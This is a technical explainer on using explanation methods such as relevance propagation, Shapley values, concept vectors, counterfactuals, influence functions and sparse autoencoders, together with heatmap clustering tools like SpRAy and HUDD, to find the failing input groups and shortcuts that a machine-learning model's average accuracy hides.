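# Using explanations to find edge cases and unreliable input regions in machine-learning models

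## Why good average accuracy hides failures, and how explanations help find them

Explanation-guided search is a way to find the kinds of input on which a machine-learning model goes wrong. An engineer runs the model on many varied inputs, computes an explanation for each decision (a record of what the decision depended on), groups similar explanations, and looks for groups that share a cause of failure. This search is needed because engineers usually measure a model by a single average.

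A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. To build a model that recognises horses in photographs, engineers collect photographs, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test the model on a separate collection of photographs not used in training, called the test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model gets right.

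A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the border between them. Training examples that lie close together tightly constrain the boundary's position, but where examples are sparse, many boundaries would fit the training data about equally well, and the one the model learns may be in the wrong place. The accuracy figure doesn't show where this has happened.

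### Edge cases, failing groups and unreliable regions

An edge case is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary properties, on which a model may behave wrongly. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic with sudden braking, where each condition is normal but the combination is rare. Some authors call such combinations "corner cases" and reserve "edge case" for one property at an extreme, such as very poor visibility. A search has to find both kinds, and "edge case" can refer to either. An input also has to be difficult to handle, so a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it doesn't make driving harder.

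*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case as a scene that differs from the training data, either because it contains a new object or because its overall look has changed. A snow-covered street can therefore be a corner case for a model trained on images from Arizona but routine for one trained on images from Norway.

A failing group is a set of actual inputs that share a property and a high error rate. Many papers call it an error slice, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) states the condition as

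$$E[\ell \mid S=1] > E[\ell] + \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average $E[\ell]$ is the error rate. $S=1$ marks the members of the group, and the analyst chooses the margin $\varepsilon$. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the group with everything outside it, and uses a margin of ten percentage points of accuracy in its experiments with trained models.

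Both papers add that the group must be coherent, meaning that a person can recognise what its members have in common. Without this condition, anyone could satisfy the definition by grouping all the errors together, and they would learn nothing from the resulting error rate of 100%.

An unreliable region is a describable part of the input space where the model's error rate is well above its average. The failing group contains only pictures that have already been collected, whereas the region also includes pictures that nobody has collected yet, so inferring the region from the group can go wrong.

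### What the average conceals

Take a constructed example. A model has 96% accuracy on 10,000 test images, so it makes 400 errors. Among the images are 100 that show pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, and the model gets 60 of them wrong. On the other 9,900 it makes 340 errors, a rate of 3.4%. If $p$ is the group's share of the test set, $e_g$ its error rate and $e_r$ the error rate of the rest, the group raises the overall error rate by

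$$p\,(e_g - e_r) = 0.01 \times (0.60 - 0.034) \approx 0.0057$$

or a little over half a percentage point. Had the model handled the dusk images as well as the others, its accuracy would have been 96.6%. Chance alone moves a 96% score on 10,000 images by about 0.4 points either way, so nobody who looks at the average would notice.

Reading the errors one by one is of limited help because the dusk images make up only 15% of them. An engineer who opens 20 errors at random will see about three. The harm also depends on where the model is deployed. At a site where a fifth of the images show dark-clothed pedestrians at dusk, its accuracy would be about 85%.

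*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known chest X-ray model's performance on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The model's overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. It was only 0.77 for untreated patients, who are the ones whose lives a missed diagnosis endangers. The easy cases dominated the overall score because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

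The headline accuracy figure sometimes leaves out the relevant kind of error. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software British police use to search the national database of custody photographs, which they do about 25,000 times a month according to the government's *Summary* (2025). With no minimum similarity score, the right photograph came first in 99.91% of searches for people in the database. That figure excludes searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is false. With the minimum score at 0.8, those searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 5.5% of Black subjects and 9.9% of Black women. Raising the minimum to 0.9 removed the false matches but cut the rate of correct matches to 91.9%. The Home Office has since procured a different algorithm.

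The laboratory could find this group because it had recorded each subject's ethnicity and gender and could split the results by both. The X-ray collection did not record chest drains; a radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the cases the model had missed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this as a general problem in medical imaging, where the failures that matter to patients often do not correspond to the information developers have recorded.

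### What explanations add to a list of errors

Explanations can show that errors which look unrelated have the same cause. The most familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, which gives each pixel, word or neuron a number for its contribution to the decision. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) studied a neural network that classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions but has no class for looking straight ahead. It classified some straight-ahead eyes as "top centre" and others as "top left", so a table of errors sorted by wrong answer would put them in different rows. The "top centre" row would also include a different kind of error, eyes whose angle was close to the border with "top right". When the researchers grouped the errors by heatmap, the straight-ahead eyes fell into one cluster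 and the borderline angles into another.

Explanations can also reveal when a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason, which a list of its errors would not show. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on horses. For some horse pictures, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images in the collection had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the decision for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted one onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

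A feature like this, which occurs with the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it, is called a shortcut. Testing didn't reveal the shortcut because the horse pictures in the test set came from the same collection and had the same tags. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, and that the measured accuracy then overstates how well the model will do on other data.

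Researchers also call such behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and showed in 1907 that Hans succeeded only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to slight, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps reached the correct number. More sums under the same conditions would have seemed to confirm that Hans could do arithmetic.

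Explanations may still need a lot of interpretation, as a recent medical study shows. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech, in some runs using only the stretches in which nobody was speaking. One collection has recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. Using a standard set of 88 acoustic features, classifiers scored 0.90 out of 1 on silence alone, compared with 0.82 on the full recordings. Explanations for this collection highlighted loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. But dysarthria also affects how loudly people speak, so the explanation alone could fit either a sound diagnosis or a shortcut. The score on silence is the reason to suspect a shortcut. These scores call for some caution because the collection has only 15 speakers, so a test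 set of one fifth would contain just three people. On one of the Parkinson's collections, classifiers did clearly worse with silence than with full speech.

### Why a group fails

The cause of a failure decides what will fix it, and a search may turn up several quite different ones.

The simplest reason for a hidden failure is that the training data contain too few examples of a certain kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur, which made up 13% of the cases. The obvious remedy is to add more images of that kind. But scarcity alone is a poor predictor of failure. The model detected 95.7% of fractures of a still rarer type, which had just 29 cases.

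When a model relies on a shortcut, more data of the same sort will not help. Another thousand X-rays in which nearly every collapsed lung has a drain would reinforce the shortcut. The training data needs collapsed lungs without drains. In practice the two causes tend to occur together, because patients without the shortcut feature are also the minority in the data. An engineer can tell the causes apart by editing the suspected feature out of an image and checking whether the model's prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

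Labels may also be ambiguous, wrong or missing. The gaze network could not have learned to output "straight ahead" from more photographs, because no such class existed until the engineers added it. Near the border between two classes, even a correct label can be arbitrary. "Top centre" ended at 112.5 degrees, but an eye at 112 degrees looks much like one at 113. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", and the model's AUC was 0.76 on that disease, against 0.91 overall. When labels are this poor, a test can also count correct answers as errors.

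Other failures come from inputs outside the model's intended use. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) reports a cluster of simulated faces in positions that a real driver is unlikely to take. Retraining on them would be wasted effort, and it makes more sense to fix the simulator. If such inputs can occur in service, the developer has to state the limit and find a way to detect inputs outside it.

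Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add faint visible signs as a separate cause. Their hip model detected only 90% of the fractures a radiologist classed as subtle. More examples may help a little, but a better image or a second reader may help more.

### From debugging by hand to searching a whole dataset

People used explanations to repair models well before they started grouping the explanations. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) presented a program that helped social scientists sort interview passages into categories. It showed the words and punctuation behind each choice, and users could correct those reasons as well as the answer. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on an email sorter. Participants understood the system 52% better than people using an ordinary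 learning system did, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) reviewed fifteen such studies in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. The earliest was from 2009, and most used simple text classifiers. The studies shared a loop in which the system explains, a person responds, and the model changes. Most explained one decision at a time, which takes a lot of human attention, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of none that had tried explaining groups of predictions. In image recognition, researchers had already begun to do this. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps over whole classes of a dataset in 2019, and Fahmy and colleagues applied a similar idea to the errors of in-car cameras in 2020.

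The full procedure now has seven steps.

1. Choose the inputs. The input pool, the collection on which explanations are computed, should be varied and should come from outside the training data, which a large network often fits so well that few errors remain in it.
2. Compute an explanation for each decision.
3. Group the explanations. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that reading them one at a time is slow and invites confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one already expects.
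4. Check the finding. Name the property that the group seems to share, change that property in some inputs, and see whether the model's answers change with it.
5. Mark out the region in terms that apply to new inputs, and measure the error rate inside it on fresh examples.
6. Repair the model, or restrict it so that a person or another sensor decides in that region.
7. Test again, inside the region and outside it, because a repair in one place can cause errors in another.

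Published methods cover different parts of this list. HUDD, Fahmy and colleagues' tool, starts only from errors, so it could not have found the horse tags. It can also retrain the network without an engineer confirming what the members of a cluster have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tags because they started from all the images of a class, including those the model classified correctly. With correct answers included, a person can no longer use error rates to choose which groups to examine, and has to look at each one and judge whether the model's reason is a good one.

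## Choosing the inputs and the kind of explanation

A search can only find failures that occur among its inputs, and it can only group them using information in the explanations. Engineers therefore have to choose the inputs and the kind of explanation before they start grouping.

### Building the input pool

Most engineers start with the held-out test set because its images are real and already labeled. It gives a reasonable estimate of ordinary error rates but, as with the horse pictures, it often contains the same shortcuts as the training data.

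An experiment by Delzer and Bender shows how badly this can mislead. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images had a pink cast and the other's had a purple one. In their sample of 1,000 images, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue came from the other. They trained on 800 images and kept 200 for validation, which engineers use to choose between versions of a model. A model that used only the colour would be right 98% of the time on either set. The trained network scored 99.0% on the validation images, but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

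At 99.0%, the network made two errors. The validation set had only two images of each rare combination, and the scores by group show that the network got both images of one combination wrong and everything else right. An engineer reviewing the errors would have seen two odd images and might well not have investigated further.

Field data, the inputs a system receives in use, can break such a pattern, because images from a third hospital will have their own colours. Field data can also contain cases nobody thought of. But they arrive without labels, and rare cases are still rare in them. Some explanations need no label, so an engineer can group the field images first and label only the groups that look suspicious.

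Simulators solve the labelling problem. The gaze network that Fahmy and colleagues studied was trained with a program that renders hundreds of eye images in a few hours and labels each one from the settings used to render it. Engineers can also use the program to generate the exact conditions that are rare on the road. With its default settings, however, it spread the head angle evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, so it produced very few images near either end, where one eye is barely visible. Knowing the settings also doesn't explain every failure. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) reports errors that could not be matched to any single setting, such as those involving a shadow that changes the apparent shape of a nose, which depends on both the light and the head position. And because a simulator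 never reproduces the real world exactly, some failures will be caused by the simulator itself.

An easier option is to corrupt ordinary images with noise, blur or darkness. The labels stay valid and the engineer knows the cause of any new error. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a pool that combines clean photographs with four kinds of corruption and two kinds of deliberate attack. Such a pool covers only the conditions the engineer chose. It also keeps the old shortcuts, because a blurred horse picture still has its blurred source tag.

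Generated images can supply combinations that the collection lacks, such as cancerous tissue in the "healthy" hospital's colours. Delzer and Bender note that earlier work generated such images even for combinations with no real examples. But someone has to check that each edited image's label is still correct, and a generator trained on the same collection is unlikely to produce an object that was never in it.

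A pool should mix these sources, and each input should be labeled with its source. Without these labels, an engineer may spend hours interpreting a group that differs from the others only because its images are simulated rather than real. Fahmy and colleagues point out that under the automotive safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, engineers are liable for hazardous situations missing from the test set, even if accuracy on that set is high.

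### Errors only, or correct answers too

Explaining only the errors reduces the work, and every resulting group contains only failures. This suits a model that already makes many mistakes. It would have been nearly useless on the tissue images, where the model made only two errors on the validation set and probably used the shortcut in many of its 198 correct answers.

Shortcuts are difficult to spot among correct answers, because valid evidence is usually present as well. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one training set. In another, they added it to a tenth of all the pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, which creates a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker might plant. They then looked for outliers in each network's internal activations. This test identified the backdoor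 pictures perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did barely better than guessing on the shortcut pictures. An aeroplane with a patch still looks like an aeroplane, whereas only the patch connects a relabelled frog with "aeroplane". Unusual activations alone therefore won't reveal a shortcut, and the engineer needs to know what the decision depended on.

Including the correct answers also has drawbacks. Many of their explanations will look sound even when the model has learned a shortcut, since only some inputs contain the feature it relies on. Rare failures can also be missed. If a model is right on 96% of the pool, a cause behind a tenth of its errors affects only 0.4% of the inputs, and grouping the whole pool may not separate those inputs from the rest.

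Correct answers also provide a baseline. Ma and colleagues compared CLIP's right and wrong answers and found that class-specific features were weaker in the failures, while features for ambiguous content or visual style were stronger. They could not have found this by looking at the failures alone. Unless computing time is very limited, it makes sense to group the errors by themselves first, then all the predictions for each class.

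### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap by working backwards through the network. An engineer uses it to find out which parts of this input contributed to this answer. The network first computes its answer as usual, while the program records each neuron's activation, or output value. The program then takes the score of the chosen class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For a neuron $i$ that feeds neurons $j$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

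$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection and $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has already received.

If an output neuron has two inputs with activations 3 and 1, and both weights are 0.5, its output is $3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2$. The first input contributed 1.5 of that, or three quarters, so it receives a relevance of 1.5. The second receives 0.5. The two relevances add up to the output. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score the network gave the class.

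If the second weight is −0.5, the output is 1 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the second input lowered the output. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares can become very large. Fahmy and colleagues use a rule that counts only positive weights, so the first input would receive the whole 1. In the middle layers, Anders and colleagues use a milder rule that favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones.

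Explaining each decision takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so explaining a whole dataset is practical. The method needs access to the network's internals and a suitable rule for each type of layer. Finding suitable rules became a problem with transformers, the design behind most language models and many vision models, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another instead of by fixed weights. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that the classic rules could not run on any of the modern vision networks it tested. AttnLRP, a version with rules for attention, handles many transformers, but networks that shrink the image between layers need further rules. Without them, the relevance fell to exactly zero in the deep layers of four such networks and more than tripled in another.

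Recent comparisons mostly favour these updated versions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models. AttnLRP gave high importance to the words that stated a constraint, such as "not allowed", and was more faithful than a plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each word's representation. An older transformer version of relevance propagation did almost as well. In biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found relevance propagation the most faithful of the methods it tested on every network that identified cell types. Relevance propagation is also becoming easier to program. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers, and covers 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, language and sound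 without model-specific code.

This preference may not last. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a newer method that scored higher than its baselines on three text datasets, though with only one language model. *HiLRP* found that one of the most widely reported faithfulness scores did not distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones on modern vision networks, so the rankings depend partly on how researchers measure faithfulness.

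### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model the players are the input features, and the value of a feature is the average difference it makes when it joins the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights the subsets so that the sum averages this change over every order in which the features could be added.

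In the two-input example, if "absent" means an activation of zero, the Shapley values are again 1.5 and 0.5, because each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Now suppose that rain and glare each leave a braking system's score unchanged on their own, but together lower it by 10 points. Whichever condition is added second accounts for the whole drop, so averaging over the two orders gives each a value of −5. This can help reveal edge cases made of ordinary conditions, although the values would be the same if each condition independently lowered the score by 5 points.

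Calculating Shapley values exactly takes much more computation as the number of features grows. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so programs sample some of the orders in which features can be added or treat patches of pixels as single features. The engineer also has to decide what replaces a missing feature, and a poor choice creates inputs that never occur. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used when a supplier keeps the network closed. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes this situation as common where companies outsource development. Shapley values are a natural choice for tables with a modest number of named columns.

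### Concept activation vectors

A heatmap can show that a patch of skin mattered without showing whether its colour, texture or outline was responsible. A concept activation vector tests a property that the engineer has named. The engineer collects inputs with and without the property, records their activations at one layer, and finds the direction in which the two sets differ. The original method trains a simple classifier to separate them and uses its weights as the vector. A newer kind, the pattern vector, is

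$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\sigma_q^2}$$

where $a$ is the activations, and $q$ is 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the others, with variance $\sigma_q^2$. With such a label, the formula reduces to the average activation with the property minus the average without it. If two neurons average 4 and 1 on images with a watermark, and 1 and 1 on images without, the vector is (3, 0).

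The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

which is how fast the class score $f$ rises as the activations move along the vector. If the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first neuron, the sensitivity to the watermark is 0.6. A positive value means that more of the property pushes the model towards that class.

Delzer and Bender generally prefer pattern vectors, citing experiments from 2025 in which these followed the concept more closely than classifier weights did when the activations were noisy. All the examples should come from one class, or the vector will also pick up the difference between classes. The computation is light, and most of the effort goes into collecting examples. The larger limitation, which Anders and colleagues stress, is that concept vectors can reveal a shortcut only if someone already suspects the property behind it.

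### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows what would have to change for the model to decide differently. Formally, it is

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x),\;\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic inputs. Without the requirement of realism, the result is often an adversarial example, an image with a faint, noise-like change that flips the answer but means nothing to a person.

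Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smiling face. For one unsmiling face, the counterfactual changed the mouth into a smile, which is a sound reason for the answer to change. For another, it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder. Anyone who compares that counterfactual with the original photograph can see that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut, without knowing in advance what to look for.

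Counterfactuals take more computation to produce than any other kind of explanation. Delzer and Bender first had to train an image generator on each dataset, and the program then adjusted every image in many small steps. They made four counterfactuals per image with a 2026 method that blocks any change it has already used, so that the four show different reasons. A good counterfactual should make a small but noticeable change to one property at a time, and these aims can conflict. The computation also grows with the number of classes, because each counterfactual covers only one change from one predicted class to another. It is usually better to make counterfactuals for a few dozen images from a group already picked out by an explanation method that needs less computation.

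### Training-data influence

When an engineer suspects wrong labels or missing examples, the useful question is which training examples led to the answer. The influence of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ is

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Up to a constant factor, the influence of a training example $z'$ on an example $z$ estimates how much the loss $L$ on $z$ would rise if the engineers removed $z'$ and retrained the model. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest, and the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. A positive influence means that the training example helped the model on $z$. A strongly negative influence means that it contributed to the error, and engineers would typically suspect that such an image is mislabelled.

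Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, explain a decision by the influence of all the training examples on it. Two errors are "wrong for the same reason" if the same training examples helped both predictions and the same ones hurt them. This defines the phrase precisely, while other methods leave the judgment to whoever inspects the group.

The Hessian of a model with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries, which is too many to compute in full. Wang and colleagues approximate it from a limited number of products between the Hessian and a vector, which a program can calculate without writing out the matrix. After that, each test example needs one gradient. The method also requires the training data and a label for every test input, so it can't be used with many purchased models or with unlabelled field data.

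### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder looks for properties inside a model without a list of concepts to start from. It is a small network that rewrites the model's activations $z$ as a longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_E^{\mathsf T} z), \qquad \hat{z} = W_D^{\mathsf T} h$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

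The autoencoder learns the weights $W_E$ and $W_D$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second part penalises the total activity of the features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. A person then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

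Ma and colleagues gave their autoencoder 49,152 features. For each image, they averaged the features over all patches and kept the 300 strongest. A second network used these to sort CLIP's answers on a large photograph collection into correct ones and three types of failure, and it was right 73.0% of the time. It reached 72.1% with all 49,152 features, so the 300 strongest were enough. It did worse with the original activations. They also tuned the features on examples of failures, which makes the features better for this task but less neutral as a description of the model. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of computation but is done only once. After that, processing a new input takes little more computation than running the model.

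### Why internal layers often group better than pixel maps

A pixel heatmap records where in the image the relevance lies. Suppose two photographs have the same watermark, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right. Their heatmaps may have no bright pixels in common, so a program that compares them pixel by pixel will treat the two decisions as unrelated. In a deeper layer, the same group of neurons may respond to the watermark wherever it appears, so averaging that group's relevance over all positions gives nearly the same number for both photographs.

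Internal layers also help when two properties occupy the same pixels. A colour cast and a background texture can both cover the whole image, so no pixel map can separate them. Delzer and Bender note that deeper layers often represent such properties in different sets of neurons, which lets a program group the decisions by the property that mattered.

The advantage of internal layers over pixels depends on the shortcut. Anders and colleagues measured how clearly the explanations fell into groups at different layers. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the groups were clearest at the pixels, because the suspicious images had a fixed layout, either the same laptop lid from the same angle or a grey border with a watermark. For "swimming trunks", an intermediate layer worked best, and one of its groups consisted of bare male torsos. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding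 Relevant Subspaces* (2022) likewise predicts, without measuring it, that its internal method will improve more on grouped heatmaps when the shortcut changes position.

A larger comparison gives only modest support to using heatmaps from internal layers. Attaoui and colleagues planted known causes of failure, such as blur, noise and darkness, in the images for six car-related networks, and counted how many each of 99 procedures recovered. The best procedure with internal heatmaps recovered an average of 76.7% of the causes, and the best with pixel heatmaps recovered 65.0%. But when the other steps were the same, internal heatmaps did better in only five of nine pairings.

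Both did worse than the best procedure without heatmaps, which grouped the images by the activations of a separate network trained on ordinary photographs and found every planted cause. The test favoured methods that respond to general appearance, since many of the planted causes changed the whole image, as blur does. A heatmap depends on which pixels drove the answer, so two blurred faces can have quite different heatmaps if a shadow falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other. But because the separate network's activations describe only the image, they can be used to group blurred images but can't show whether the model relied on a source tag.

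The choice therefore depends on the data and on what the engineer suspects. If they don't suspect anything yet, relevance at several layers is a reasonable place to start because it takes little compute and needs no labels.

| Data | Suspected cause | Explanation to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A mark in a fixed place | Pixel heatmap from relevance propagation | Access to the model's internals |
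| Images | An object or mark that changes position | Relevance at an internal layer | Access to the model's internals |
| Images | Blur, noise or darkness | Features from a separate pretrained network, which describe the image and not the decision | The images only |
| Images | A property someone can already name | Concept activation vector | Examples with and without the property |
| Images | Two plausible reasons for the same few decisions | Counterfactuals | An image generator and much computing time |
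| Text | A word or instruction given too much or too little weight | Relevance propagation with rules for attention | Access to the model's internals |
| Tables | A combination of recorded conditions | Shapley values | The model's outputs only |
| Images or text | A property nobody has named | Sparse autoencoder features | Many recorded activations |
| Any | Wrong labels or misleading training examples | Training-data influence | The training data and labelled test inputs |

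## Grouping heatmaps to find shared causes of failure

A program can treat each decision's heatmap as a list of numbers and measure how far apart any two lists are. Decisions that depend on the same evidence should have similar heatmaps, so a group of similar heatmaps may point to a shared cause. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of all the images in a class. A year later, Fahmy and colleagues built HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks), which groups only the heatmaps of errors.

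Suppose an engineer reduces each heatmap to three numbers: the shares of relevance that fall on the object, on the background and on a tag in the corner.

| Picture | Object | Background | Corner tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The distance between two heatmaps $h$ and $h'$ is the ordinary straight-line distance:

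$$d(h, h') = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - h'_i)^2}$$

For A and B the distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.14$, and C and D are equally close. Any picture in one pair is between 0.88 and 0.99 away from any picture in the other. The two groups are easy to see here, but with thousands of heatmaps of thousands of numbers each, a program has to find the groups and decide how many there are.

### Spectral relevance analysis

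SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image of a class. The program shrinks the heatmaps to one small, uniform size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the statistics more manageable. It then builds a similarity graph, a network in which each heatmap is a point and links join similar heatmaps. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the program links each heatmap only to its nearest neighbours, and the strength of a link is

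$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(h_i, h_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the link between A and B has a strength of 0.89, as does the link between C and D. Even if the program keeps all the links between the pairs, none is stronger than 0.013, so the graph has almost come apart into two pieces.

The program detects such pieces with the graph's Laplacian matrix,

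$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $S$ is the table of link strengths, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each picture's total link strength, and $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of $L$ assigns one number to each picture in such a way that multiplying by $L$ only rescales the numbers, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, strongly linked pictures have nearly the same number. Giving every picture the same number always satisfies this, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0.

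In the example, the four eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1.98 and 1.98. The eigenvector for 0.04 has values of about 1 for A and B and about −1 for C and D, so it separates the pictures with the tag from the others. In general, a graph has about one eigenvalue near zero for each nearly separate piece. The engineer therefore looks for the eigengap, a sudden jump in the eigenvalues. Here the jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups.

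The program then uses the first few eigenvectors as coordinates for each picture, and a standard clustering method groups the pictures by those coordinates. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't explain why they chose this over clustering the heatmaps directly. Delzer and Bender suggest that it works better for irregularly shaped clusters. Finally, a person looks at each cluster and decides what its pictures have in common.

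Lapuschkin and colleagues ran this on the horse pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and got four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and its rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. This split probably comes from resizing all the heatmaps to one shape, which moves and stretches the tag differently in the two formats. One cause can therefore produce several clusters, so the number of clusters isn't a reliable count of causes.

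The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps, so the horse result mainly shows that SpRAy can find a known shortcut without any prior information about it. The aeroplane result is stronger evidence because it revealed a shortcut the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. A neural network trained on photographs from the same benchmark needed square inputs, so a program filled in the borders of pictures that weren't square. On aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, and the network relied on the padding for the pictures in one of the clusters. When the researchers changed how the program padded the pictures, the network's output changed strongly.

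### Clustering only the errors

Fahmy and colleagues designed HUDD for safety engineers who need a list of the situations in which a network fails. HUDD runs the network on a labelled test set, keeps the images the network gets wrong, and computes heatmaps for its internal layers. These heatmaps can be large, with 43,264 entries (169 × 256) at the eighth layer of AlexNet, the design behind five of the six networks the team tested.

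Relevance values have different ranges in different layers, so the program rescales each entry $H$ of a heatmap at layer $L$:

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{H - \min_L}{\max_L - \min_L}$$

The minimum and maximum come from all the heatmaps at that layer. Rescaling lets the program compare one layer's clusters with another's. It doesn't change which heatmaps within a layer are closest to each other. In the example, the values range from 0 to 0.8, so every distance grows by a quarter.

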